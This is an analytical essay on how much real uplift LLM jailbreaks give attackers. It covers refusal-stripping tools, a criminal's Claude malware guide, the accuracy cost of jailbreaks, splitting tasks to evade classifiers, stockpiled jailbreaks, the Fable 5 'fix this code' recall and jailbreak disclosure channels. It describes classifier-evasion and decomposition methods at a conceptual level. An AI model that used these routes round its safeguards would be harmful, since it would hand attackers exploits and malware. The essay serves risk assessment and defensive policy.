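uplift = success rate when attacking the strong model − success rate when simply asking the weak model

Suppose an attacker completes 60% of a set of harmful tasks by jailbreaking a strong model and 50% by asking a weak one. The uplift from the jailbreak is 10 percentage points, even if the jailbreak gets past the strong model's safeguards every time.

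An attack success rate doesn't measure how much attackers could already get without the new attack. On two parts of HarmBench, a common test of harmful requests, Brown and colleagues found that most of the models they tried scored over 80% with one simple jailbreak, and that weak models did well too. A new attack that scored 100% on the same requests would add less than 20 points to what an attacker could already get from most of those models.

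Download counts are even weaker evidence of uplift, because one person may download a dozen models and use none of them for harm, and a criminal who does use one might have done just as well without it.

The next-best option also depends on the attacker. A novice might otherwise use a search engine, while a state hacking group has its own specialists. The same tool can therefore help the novice a lot and the hacking group hardly at all. Kapoor and Bommasani apply the same reasoning to releasing a whole model when they ask for evidence of marginal risk.

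### Heretic and thousands of altered models

Heretic is a free program that uses the discovery by Arditi and colleagues to remove refusals from open-weight models. In May 2026, Financial Times journalists used it to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes on ordinary hardware, according to their report, reprinted in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code for stealing credit card details.

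Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025, and that users had downloaded those models 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its launch. These are his own figures, but Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) gives a separate count that shows similar growth. Hugging Face, a site where people share models, listed over 6,000 models altered by this technique in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

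Google replied that the technique is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it tests its open models rigorously before launch. Such testing can keep a dangerously capable model from being released, but it can't ensure that a downloaded copy keeps refusing harmful requests. Meta declined to comment. Alice, the AI security company that ran the tests with the journalists, hadn't told Google or Meta about its findings beforehand.

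Altering a model has become easier. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, says the job once took a senior data scientist and now takes a $400 laptop. But attackers' abilities may not have grown as fast as the number of altered models. An attacker needs only one suitable copy, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a single altered copy can spread to many users. Anyone who downloads a finished copy doesn't need Heretic. The tool's main effect is probably that more models are altered, and sooner.

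An altered copy is also no more capable than the original. Running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect most misuse of these models to come from well-resourced groups. A novice with a cheap laptop can only run a much smaller model. The Financial Times didn't report whether its altered models gave better answers than a web search or an older altered model would have.

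Heretic's method came from published research, and Clubic's *Ce petit outil open source peut rendre une IA totalement sans filtre* traces a rival program to the same paper. People could already download models without refusals before Heretic, since roughly 600 altered models date from 2024. Easier tools may explain the later tenfold rise, but people also had more open-weight models to alter by then.

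Nobody can say how much crime has followed, because the models run on their users' own computers, where developers can't see the requests. Alice found a user of a cybercrime forum recommending Heretic to someone who wanted help with scam calls. The recommendation shows criminal interest, but not whether anyone made the calls or whether a model without refusals made them more convincing. Schwartz says altered models also have legitimate uses, such as security research. Weidmann compares AI models to search engines and thinks criminals use them because they are tools. If his comparison is right, altered models add little to what attackers already have, but the comparison weakens as open-weight models become able to do work that search engines can't.

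### A criminal product in three months

A Russian-speaking criminal who calls himself Trim seems to have needed little from researchers. On a crime forum, he posted a guide to six ways of getting Anthropic's Claude Opus to write malware, according to *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026), a report for the security company Cato Networks. The report dates the post to 13 March 2026, but *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026), citing the same research, gives 31 March. On 21 June, Trim returned with AI Pentest Checker, a product that looks for security flaws in websites. He advertised a finished report in under ten minutes.

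The product combines Claude Opus 4.8 and an open-weight model, GLM-5, with 14 conventional scanning tools. Trim got access to Claude with a $4 key from an unofficial reseller. A customer could run the scanning tools without any AI, so the uplift is whatever Claude and GLM-5 add, either by finding more flaws or by reducing the effort and skill the customer needs. Maor doesn't report how many flaws the product found, how many people bought it or whether it led to any break-ins. In June, Trim was still offering free access to the first 50 testers and looking for business partners.

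Trim's guide also suggested switching to another model if Claude refused. One option was a copy of GLM-5 with its refusals removed, running on a server rented for $3 an hour. For someone willing to use that copy, jailbreaking Claude helps only to the extent that Claude is better than GLM-5.

Maor doesn't trace any of the six methods to a research paper or a released attack tool. Trim presented them as techniques his income depended on, and another forum user replied that they worked. Trim also claimed to have adapted part of his product from a leaked system prompt, the hidden instructions that Anthropic gives its Fable 5 model. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) records that another Russian-language criminal claimed to have extracted that prompt on 10 June, a day after the model's release. The product therefore most likely came from the attackers' own work and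 ordinary security software. But Trim may have learned some of his methods from published research without citing it, since a criminal has little reason to do so.

Maor describes Trim as an early example of a broader trend. ZeroFox found jailbreaks for Claude models offered in a Telegram channel, so Trim isn't alone in the market. But Maor's company and ZeroFox both sell protection against such criminals, and an advertisement is weak evidence that a product works.

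### The quality of jailbroken answers

A jailbreak can succeed and still produce a useless answer. Checking this is difficult, because few researchers can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, and testing them would be dangerous. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. They then jailbroke the models and checked whether the answers were right. The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy that the model lost:

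tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

The researchers counted only the questions that the jailbroken model answered, so that refusals wouldn't look like mistakes. The highest tax, or relative loss of accuracy, was 92%, in mathematics. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of one set of school problems. With a tax of that size, it would solve fewer than 8% of those it answered.

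Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often a jailbreak worked and how good the answers were. Two jailbreaks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer over 99% of a set of mathematics problems reworded to involve subjects such as bombs, but accuracy dropped by as much as 26%. Attacks that used another language model to keep rewriting the request reduced accuracy the most. Retraining a model or showing it many examples of harmful questions with answers barely reduced accuracy. An attacker who knows this can choose a method that preserves more of the model's accuracy. Arditi and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction also reduces accuracy only slightly.

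*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy less in stronger models, a trend Nikolić and colleagues did not see across three sizes of Llama 3.1. The study tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using biology questions. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it had the most time to reason. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on every test than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Part of the explanation is that many of the jailbreaks disguised the question in a code, and stronger models are better at decoding it.

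A smaller jailbreak tax can greatly increase uplift. Suppose a strong model answers 80% of questions correctly before it is jailbroken, and a free, unguarded model answers 50%. With a tax of 33.1%, the jailbroken model answers about 54% correctly, 4 points more than the free model. With a tax of 7.7%, it answers about 74%, a gain of 24 points.

Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on longer tasks that require a model to act as well as answer. In a preliminary test on such tasks, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. But OpenAI's best jailbreak hardly affected GPT-5.6 Sol's score on cybersecurity tasks, so a large loss isn't inevitable. Zhu and colleagues tested only one company's models on harmless questions, and they recommend measuring the loss for each combination of model, jailbreak and task.

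They also tested Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a published method that searches automatically for text that gets past classifiers. Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy under this method, which evaded blocking 92–100% of the time on the three models guarded by Anthropic's classifiers. The method combined evasion with good answers better than every other jailbreak in the comparison, so publishing research like this could give attackers real help. An attacker who has only the paper would still need the skill to build the software and the resources to run the search.

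### Models that help without a jailbreak

Some models help with an attack when the user just asks. In September 2026, the AI company Scale sent 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse to six models and had another model judge the answers. An answer counted as a violation if it was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16% and the best two under 1%.

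The open-weight model already gives usable help on 44% of these prompts without an attack tool, so a tool such as Heretic can add violations on at most the other 56%. Jailbreaking a closed model helps an attacker only to the extent that the closed model gives better help than the open-weight one.

The test doesn't measure that difference in quality. Each prompt was a single message, and a specific answer may still contain code that doesn't run. The prompts also included 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate, so the 44% partly reflects those tactics. Scale separately grades how much work an answer leaves for the user, but it compares the answer with having no help, and an attacker may already have another model. Scale also sells red teaming, but the gap it found is too large to dismiss for that reason.

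Oathout and colleagues conclude that a closed model protects nobody by refusing to explain how a port scanner works, because attackers will switch to a more permissive model while honest developers lose help. This argument is convincing for basic knowledge but weaker for difficult work that only the best models can do, because attackers may have no equally good alternative.

### Harmful tasks in harmless-looking parts

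An attacker can also split a harmful task into questions that each look harmless. A weak model without safeguards can plan the questions, have a strong model answer them, and combine the answers. Because no single answer has to break the strong model's rules, the attacker may not need a jailbreak.

Brown and colleagues tested this on 50 biosecurity questions. They began with 4,800 machine-written candidates and kept only those that strong models could answer, that well-guarded models refused and that weak models usually got wrong. The table shows the share of correct answers for some of the models they attacked:

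| Model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Task divided into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Dividing the task beat jailbreaks by the most on GPT-5, the model that resisted jailbreaks best. The score from dividing the task was 49 points higher than from asking directly, but the uplift is smaller because the questions were multiple choice and the weak model could guess. If guessing gave the right answer a quarter of the time, the uplift would be about 26 points. The last column comes from a version of the method in which Brown and colleagues trained the weak model to ask better questions. The untrained version scored 45.3% on GPT-5, so most of the gain didn't depend on their specialised tool.

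Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, found the same weakness in AI agents, which can use software as well as answer questions. They wrote 253 harmful tasks, such as stealing data or tampering with records, and used a language model to divide each into about six parts. Three safety classifiers each classified roughly 97% of the parts as harmless when the parts were checked separately. Leading agents refused the whole tasks far more often than the divided ones.

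Attackers already split attacks into smaller tasks. Kothamasu and colleagues cite the example of a group backed by the Chinese state, which used Anthropic's coding tool against about thirty organisations in a campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025. Oathout and colleagues quote an estimate that the AI did 80–90% of the work. That share doesn't measure uplift, because such a group could probably have done much of the work itself with more people and time. Academic papers had described dividing tasks by 2024, but the idea of splitting up a suspicious job is old, and there is no public evidence that the group took it from those papers.

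Real harm by someone who used an AI model doesn't prove that the model added to what they could already do. Brown and colleagues describe a man who consulted ChatGPT before detonating a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He asked, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, which he could have looked up with a search engine.

Withholding jailbreaks wouldn't prevent any of this. Brown and colleagues suggest that companies look for patterns across all of a user's requests, since the harmful purpose may show only when someone reads them together. An attacker could then spread the requests over several accounts or several companies' models.

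### Attackers who save their best methods

All of this evidence comes from attacks that somebody has tested, sold or detected. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that skilled attackers may be saving stronger methods for later. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover and block, and an attacker who waits will have a more capable model to misuse.

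The essay turns this into a small model. Let h be the jailbreak's half-life, the number of months after which it has an even chance of still working. Let τ be the number of months that AI capability takes to double, and suppose each doubling adds as much value as the jailbreak has today. The expected value of waiting Δ months, compared with using the jailbreak now, is then:

2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

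The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is how much more it would be worth. The value is highest at Δ = h/ln 2 − τ, or at Δ = 0 if that number is negative.

The essay estimates τ at about 4.3 months, based on measurements of the length of tasks AI models can complete. An attacker whose jailbreak has a half-life of a year should then wait about 13 months to use it, which raises the jailbreak's expected value to 1.9 times its current value. If the half-life is under three months, the attacker should use it immediately.

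The model assumes a patient attacker who has no pressing need for money and no rival about to use the same method. That may describe a well-funded intelligence service, and the essay compares such jailbreaks to the undisclosed software flaws that some groups stockpile. Trim, who gave away six methods to build a reputation, doesn't fit this description. The model also assumes that waiting has no other drawback, but a spy may need a particular organisation's secrets this year.

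If some attackers do hold back, observed misuse understates what they can do, and a year with little observed misuse doesn't prove that the safeguards work. But this reasoning can't establish how many such attackers exist, because outsiders can't tell a hidden stockpile from no stockpile. Criminal advertisements may overstate what attackers can do, since sellers have an incentive to exaggerate.

A published attack tool adds little for an attacker who already has something better. It may reduce the value of a jailbreak the attacker has saved, if it leads developers to block the same weakness. In the essay's model, shortening the jailbreak's half-life from twelve months to six cuts its highest expected value from 1.9 times what it is worth now to 1.2 times. Private red teaming can have the same effect without giving the method to anyone else, if the developer fixes the weakness.

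## The Fable 5 dispute: when a request for a repair reveals a weakness

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and reported it privately to Anthropic. Within days, the US government acted on the finding and the model was offline for everyone. According to the fullest public account, the researchers did this by asking the model to repair some code. The dispute that followed was largely about whether such a request counts as an attack.

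### From release to recall and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers meant to block access to the model's hacking skills. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, government testers and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

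Amazon's researchers found their narrower method within days. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also described the jailbreak to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say it came up during a call that officials had scheduled about something else. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, cite a source who said Amazon was answering a government request for feedback.

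The next day, officials demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A source at the company told Axios that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes and no details of the threat (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, says Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to do either. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026).

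That afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls. Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to either model, even someone living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to negotiate. Officials told Axios that they expected to meet Nicholas Carlini, whose views on disclosure depend on whether a flaw can be patched. On 26 June, the government let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

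### Why a repair discloses the flaw

The most detailed public description of the report comes from Katie Moussouris, a specialist in handling software flaws, who read it at Anthropic's request. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, she says the researchers gave three Anthropic models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted others. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the patches.

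Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses. Suppose a shop's website lets customers open their invoices by number but never checks whose invoice it is. A model that repairs the code will add that check. Anyone who compares the two versions can then see that a customer could read other people's invoices on the old site by changing the number.

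A script that tests the patch reveals more, because it has to check that a request for somebody else's invoice succeeds on the old version and fails on the new one. The same script can be used to attack a shop that still runs the old version. For other flaws, a test may only make the program crash, while an intruder needs to take control of it, which can take much more skill.

This may explain why the two accounts of the report differ. Moussouris describes scripts for testing patches, while Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Both could be describing the same code.

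An attacker who asks a model to fix someone else's program gets both the flaw and the patch, while the people running the program have neither. The usual argument for reporting software flaws, that a patch exists by the time attackers read the report, doesn't hold in this case. A maintainer who makes the same request can apply the repair and protect every user who updates. With open-source code, which anyone can download, the model may have no way to tell the attacker from the maintainer.

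### What the technique added

After the recall, Anthropic tried the tasks from the Amazon report on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Fable 5 had shown how to exploit one of them, and all eight models Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model. Fable 5 therefore provided almost no uplift on these tasks.

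The comparison is good evidence about the reported flaws, but it can't show how well the technique would work on harder ones. A flaw that every model finds is too easy to reveal differences between them. A more informative test would be to make the same request about code with flaws that only Mythos-class models can find, and check whether Fable 5 fixes them. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but its account doesn't describe such a test.

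About 100 security professionals, from companies including Nvidia and Google, signed an open letter making a similar case to Anthropic's. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that they called Mythos-class models very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" at it. Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read the Amazon report. But they use other models for the same work every day, so they could speak about those from experience.

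### What worried the government and Amazon

Anthropic itself had called the hacking skills of Mythos-class models too dangerous for general release. Fable 5 made such a model available to the public, with safeguards as the only barrier to those skills. Lutnick wrote to the company that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof".

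Anthropic found the answers that had got through the safeguards ordinary, while officials worried about what the model behind those safeguards might let out next. One official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On that view, it hardly matters that Haiku 4.5 could produce the same demonstration.

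The government's reasoning supports a short pause to test the technique on harder flaws, but it's less convincing as a justification for what officials did. A company can't do much to repair a problem in 90 minutes without a written description of it. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to. Legal specialists also doubted that export law covers a model that customers use over the internet without receiving a copy.

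The White House may have had another motive. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a source who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised this suspicion in their talks about the jailbreak. If the suspicion was a large part of the White House's concern, no repair to Fable 5's classifiers could have resolved it.

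Amazon has said little about its report. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, a post by the security chief of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says the safeguards are mainly meant to keep adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research". The post also says Amazon's red team helped Anthropic improve the safeguards, and it welcomes the model's return. Amazon may therefore have wanted a repair but not a recall.

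### Who had read the report

In mid-June, Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. The public knows its contents mainly through her and Anthropic, both of whom opposed the controls. Officials may have had other evidence. Axios reports that at least five other companies contacted the administration about Fable 5, and *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that researchers at several companies had jailbroken it. Anthropic, however, understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

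Anthropic and Amazon both had a financial stake in the dispute. Anthropic had filed to go public and had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, so it had a strong reason to call the jailbreak minor. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to Fable 5 through its cloud service. The recall hurt Amazon financially, so its report is unlikely to have been a commercial attack on Anthropic.

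The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports some controls on AI exports, questioned whether national security was the real reason.

Moussouris told a reporter for The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Her company sells services for managing software flaws, and she has opposed broad export controls on security tools for years. She also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, the department she was criticising.

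Publishing the report would have let other specialists check these accounts. It would also have been fairly safe if Anthropic and Moussouris are right, since the technique is now public and other models can find the same flaws. If the technique could unlock more, as officials claim, they had reason to keep the details private but could still have shown them to independent experts.

### The harm to defenders

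Moussouris objected mainly that the controls took a valuable tool from defenders and left attackers with plenty of alternatives. Security teams find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. She compared the controls with a 2013 agreement among governments, under the Wassenaar Arrangement, to restrict exports of "intrusion software". Its broad wording also covered reporting flaws and responding to break-ins. She spent years on a US expert group that eventually won exemptions for defensive work.

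The controls harmed defenders, because most of Fable 5's users lost access for almost three weeks, as did organisations using Mythos 5 to secure their own software. Her claim that the controls did nothing to impede attackers is harder to defend. She also wrote that many foreign and open-weight models would match Fable and Mythos "within months". If that's right, Anthropic's models were still somewhat ahead in June, and keeping them from attackers could have been of some use until the others caught up.

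Moussouris also argued that developers couldn't meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse at defence.

### A patch and its false alarms

Anthropic responded by training a classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In the few that get through, the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

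Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws. If the classifier diverts an attacker's request to Opus 4.8, the attacker may therefore still get the information that caused the dispute. The new classifier is useful only if the same technique could have led Fable 5 to flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss. Anthropic's repair makes more sense if the government's view of the danger is right than if Anthropic's is.

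The classifier can block the behaviour but doesn't remove its cause. It may catch some rewordings, since Anthropic trained it on the behaviour as well as the particular request, but the 99% figure applies to the specific technique that Amazon reported. The behaviour arises because repairing code requires the ability to find what's wrong with it. No training can separate those abilities completely, so Moussouris was right that the behaviour has no clean fix, but wrong if she meant that nobody could block it.

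Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It hasn't said how many more, but even a low error rate can affect many people because nearly all requests are harmless. If 10 of every 10,000 coding requests come from attackers, a classifier that catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will stop about 10 malicious requests and 200 harmless ones. A stricter classifier that wrongly flags 4% would block about 200 more harmless requests and, at best, catch the occasional malicious request that the first one missed.

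These numbers alone aren't enough to conclude that the classifier does more harm than good. Preventing one attack on a hospital might justify diverting thousands of requests, particularly since users still get an answer from Opus 4.8, though that answer may be worse. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may also have been harder, so the classifiers aren't necessarily responsible for the whole difference.

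In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that the burden falls on those least able to bear it, because most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5 and their programmers have to work with whatever Fable 5's classifiers allow. She also thinks other US companies will make their safeguards oversensitive to avoid facing export controls themselves.

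Anthropic has since revised Fable 5's biology classifier so that it blocks far fewer harmless requests than at launch, and has promised to keep refining the cybersecurity classifier. False alarms may be harder to reduce for code repair because harmless and harmful requests can be identical.

### Four categories of cyber use

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block:

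| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
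| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, fixing simple or already identified flaws | Allow |

With the Amazon technique, one short request and some manual work afterwards can span three risk categories. Fixing a publicly known flaw is benign, finding a planted flaw that other models would also detect is low-risk dual use, and writing code that exploits it is high-risk.

The boundary between low and high risk is also hard for a classifier to apply, because it depends on whether other models could find the same flaw. Nobody knows which flaw the model will find until it has searched for one. A classifier that checks answers has access to the flaw, but it would still need information about what every competing model can do. Blocking too much is one way to handle that uncertainty.

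For high-risk work, Anthropic says the difference between legitimate and harmful use is who is asking and whether they have permission. The same is true of a request to fix code. A system that confirmed that users maintain the software they submit would address the cause more directly than another classifier, but it would also exclude volunteers who find flaws in other people's projects.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

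The dispute escalated partly because there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* supports the idea, comparing the scale to the standard severity scores for software flaws. It argues that because jailbreaks will never be fully solved, organisations need a common measure to decide which ones to deal with first.

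An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to get a provisional level. The table applies them to the Amazon technique, using the public accounts of it:

| Axis | What raises the score | The Amazon technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Taking attackers further beyond the tools they already have | Zero on Anthropic's tests, possibly high on the government's view |
| Breadth | Working on more targets and kinds of attack | Several flaws in the report, but perhaps only one kind of task |
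| Ease of weaponization | Needing less effort and skill with AI models to produce an attack | A simple request, followed by several manual steps |
| Discoverability | Being easier for an attacker to obtain | High, now that the method is public |

The assessor can raise the final level, for example if a jailbreak reveals a new and critical flaw in widely used software, but can't lower it. A score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment at CJS-0, whatever the jailbreak would have scored on the other axes. Based on Anthropic's tests, the technique that led to the recall of two models would therefore get the lowest rating. Anthropic helped write the scale after the dispute, so it's fair to ask whether that rule favors the company.

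The draft uses Log4Shell to explain why capability gain comes first. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a logging component that a huge number of programs use, and it became public in December 2021. The draft assumes that no other tool could find the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that made a model find it would have given the attacker a way into countless unpatched systems. If a model finds the same flaw today, the attacker gains nothing, because every security scanner already detects it.

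If finding the flaw counts as 1 and failing to find it as 0, the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 in 2021 and 1 − 1 = 0 today. The model does the same thing both times, but its rating falls to CJS-0 because the public tools have improved. A rating is therefore valid only for the date of the assessment.

Comparing a jailbreak with what existing tools can do helps a developer decide which reports to handle first, but it can also give the developer an excuse not to act. Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly by pointing to what GPT-5.5 could do, and OpenAI could defend GPT-5.5 by pointing to Opus 4.8. If each company rates its own jailbreaks against the others' models, they may all score them at zero even though attackers have several models to choose from. IT Brief New Zealand notes that a jailbreak can also count as severe if it greatly reduces the expertise, time or resources an attacker needs, which should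 catch some of these cases.

The rule that stops the assessment at zero also causes a problem when someone demonstrates a technique on an easy flaw because it was convenient to test. The technique then gets CJS-0 before anyone has considered how many harder flaws it might reveal. Anthropic calls the scale an early draft and has asked for criticism. One improvement would be to require assessors to try a technique on the hardest flaws the model can find before they score its capability gain.

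## Reporting model flaws to developers

A severity scale is useful only once a jailbreak has been reported to someone who can rate it. Amazon could take its finding directly to Anthropic and the Treasury Secretary, but most researchers must use the channels developers offer the public. Those channels are reliable for software flaws but much less consistent for model flaws.

### A software flaw from report to publication

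Suppose a researcher finds that a form on Anthropic's website is open to SQL injection. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), the flaw goes through five steps:

1. Report: the researcher tells Anthropic where the flaw is and how to reproduce it.
2. Confirm: Anthropic acknowledges the report within three business days and checks that the flaw is real.
3. Embargo: the researcher keeps the flaw private until Anthropic gives written notice, but may report similar flaws to other companies.
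4. Repair: Anthropic fixes the flaw as far as it can.
5. Publish: the two sides agree on a date, and the researcher can tell everyone.

Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. It also promises not to take legal action against anyone who follows its policy in good faith. OpenAI has similar rules for software flaws and aims to authorise publication within 90 days of a report.

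Each of these steps is harder if the researcher has instead found a universal jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons.

### Where a jailbreak report goes

Barton-Cooper and Gleave, writing in August 2026, say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) either exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes or have no programme. OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes called bug bounties that pay people for finding jailbreaks involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a researcher who can't or won't join one has nowhere safe to report such a jailbreak.

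The companies' own terms offer a little more than that:

| Developer | Open to anyone | Paid, by application |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An email address for jailbreaks, and a separate channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that reveals biological threat information |
| OpenAI | A web form for problems with a model's behaviour | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that passes a biology test |
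| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form inside its products | Jailbreaks excluded from its bounty |
| xAI | An email address for model safety problems | Jailbreaks excluded from its bounty |

Outsiders can therefore report model flaws to Anthropic and OpenAI, contrary to the claim that they have nowhere to do so, but the public channels for this offer fewer assurances than those for software flaws. Anthropic asks for enough detail to reproduce a jailbreak, but its disclosure policy excludes adversarial testing of its models. Someone who emails a jailbreak can't be sure that the three-day acknowledgement or the promise about legal action applies.

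Developers may also give no substantive answer to reports sent to the right address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to the address xAI gives for jailbreak reports. He attached screenshots of the model's answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, although xAI tells users on its *Trust & Safety* page, "We take every report seriously." The company may have acted on the report without telling him, but he had no way to find out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of liability discourages replies, though understaffing would explain this case equally well.

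They also tried Google's feedback tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but can't describe the method that produced it, and Google sends no acknowledgement. Google warns on its legal form that it may take no action.

Good contacts at a developer help, but they don't ensure that a reported flaw gets fixed. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release. He says the companies listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for repairs and don't promise to act.

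### Confirming and grading a jailbreak

After reading a report, the developer has to reproduce the jailbreak. Google says in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that even a clear report with a video sometimes isn't enough to do this. Closely related models answer differently, and a problem can disappear after an update and later return. When an attack fails, the staff can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works only about once in a hundred tries.

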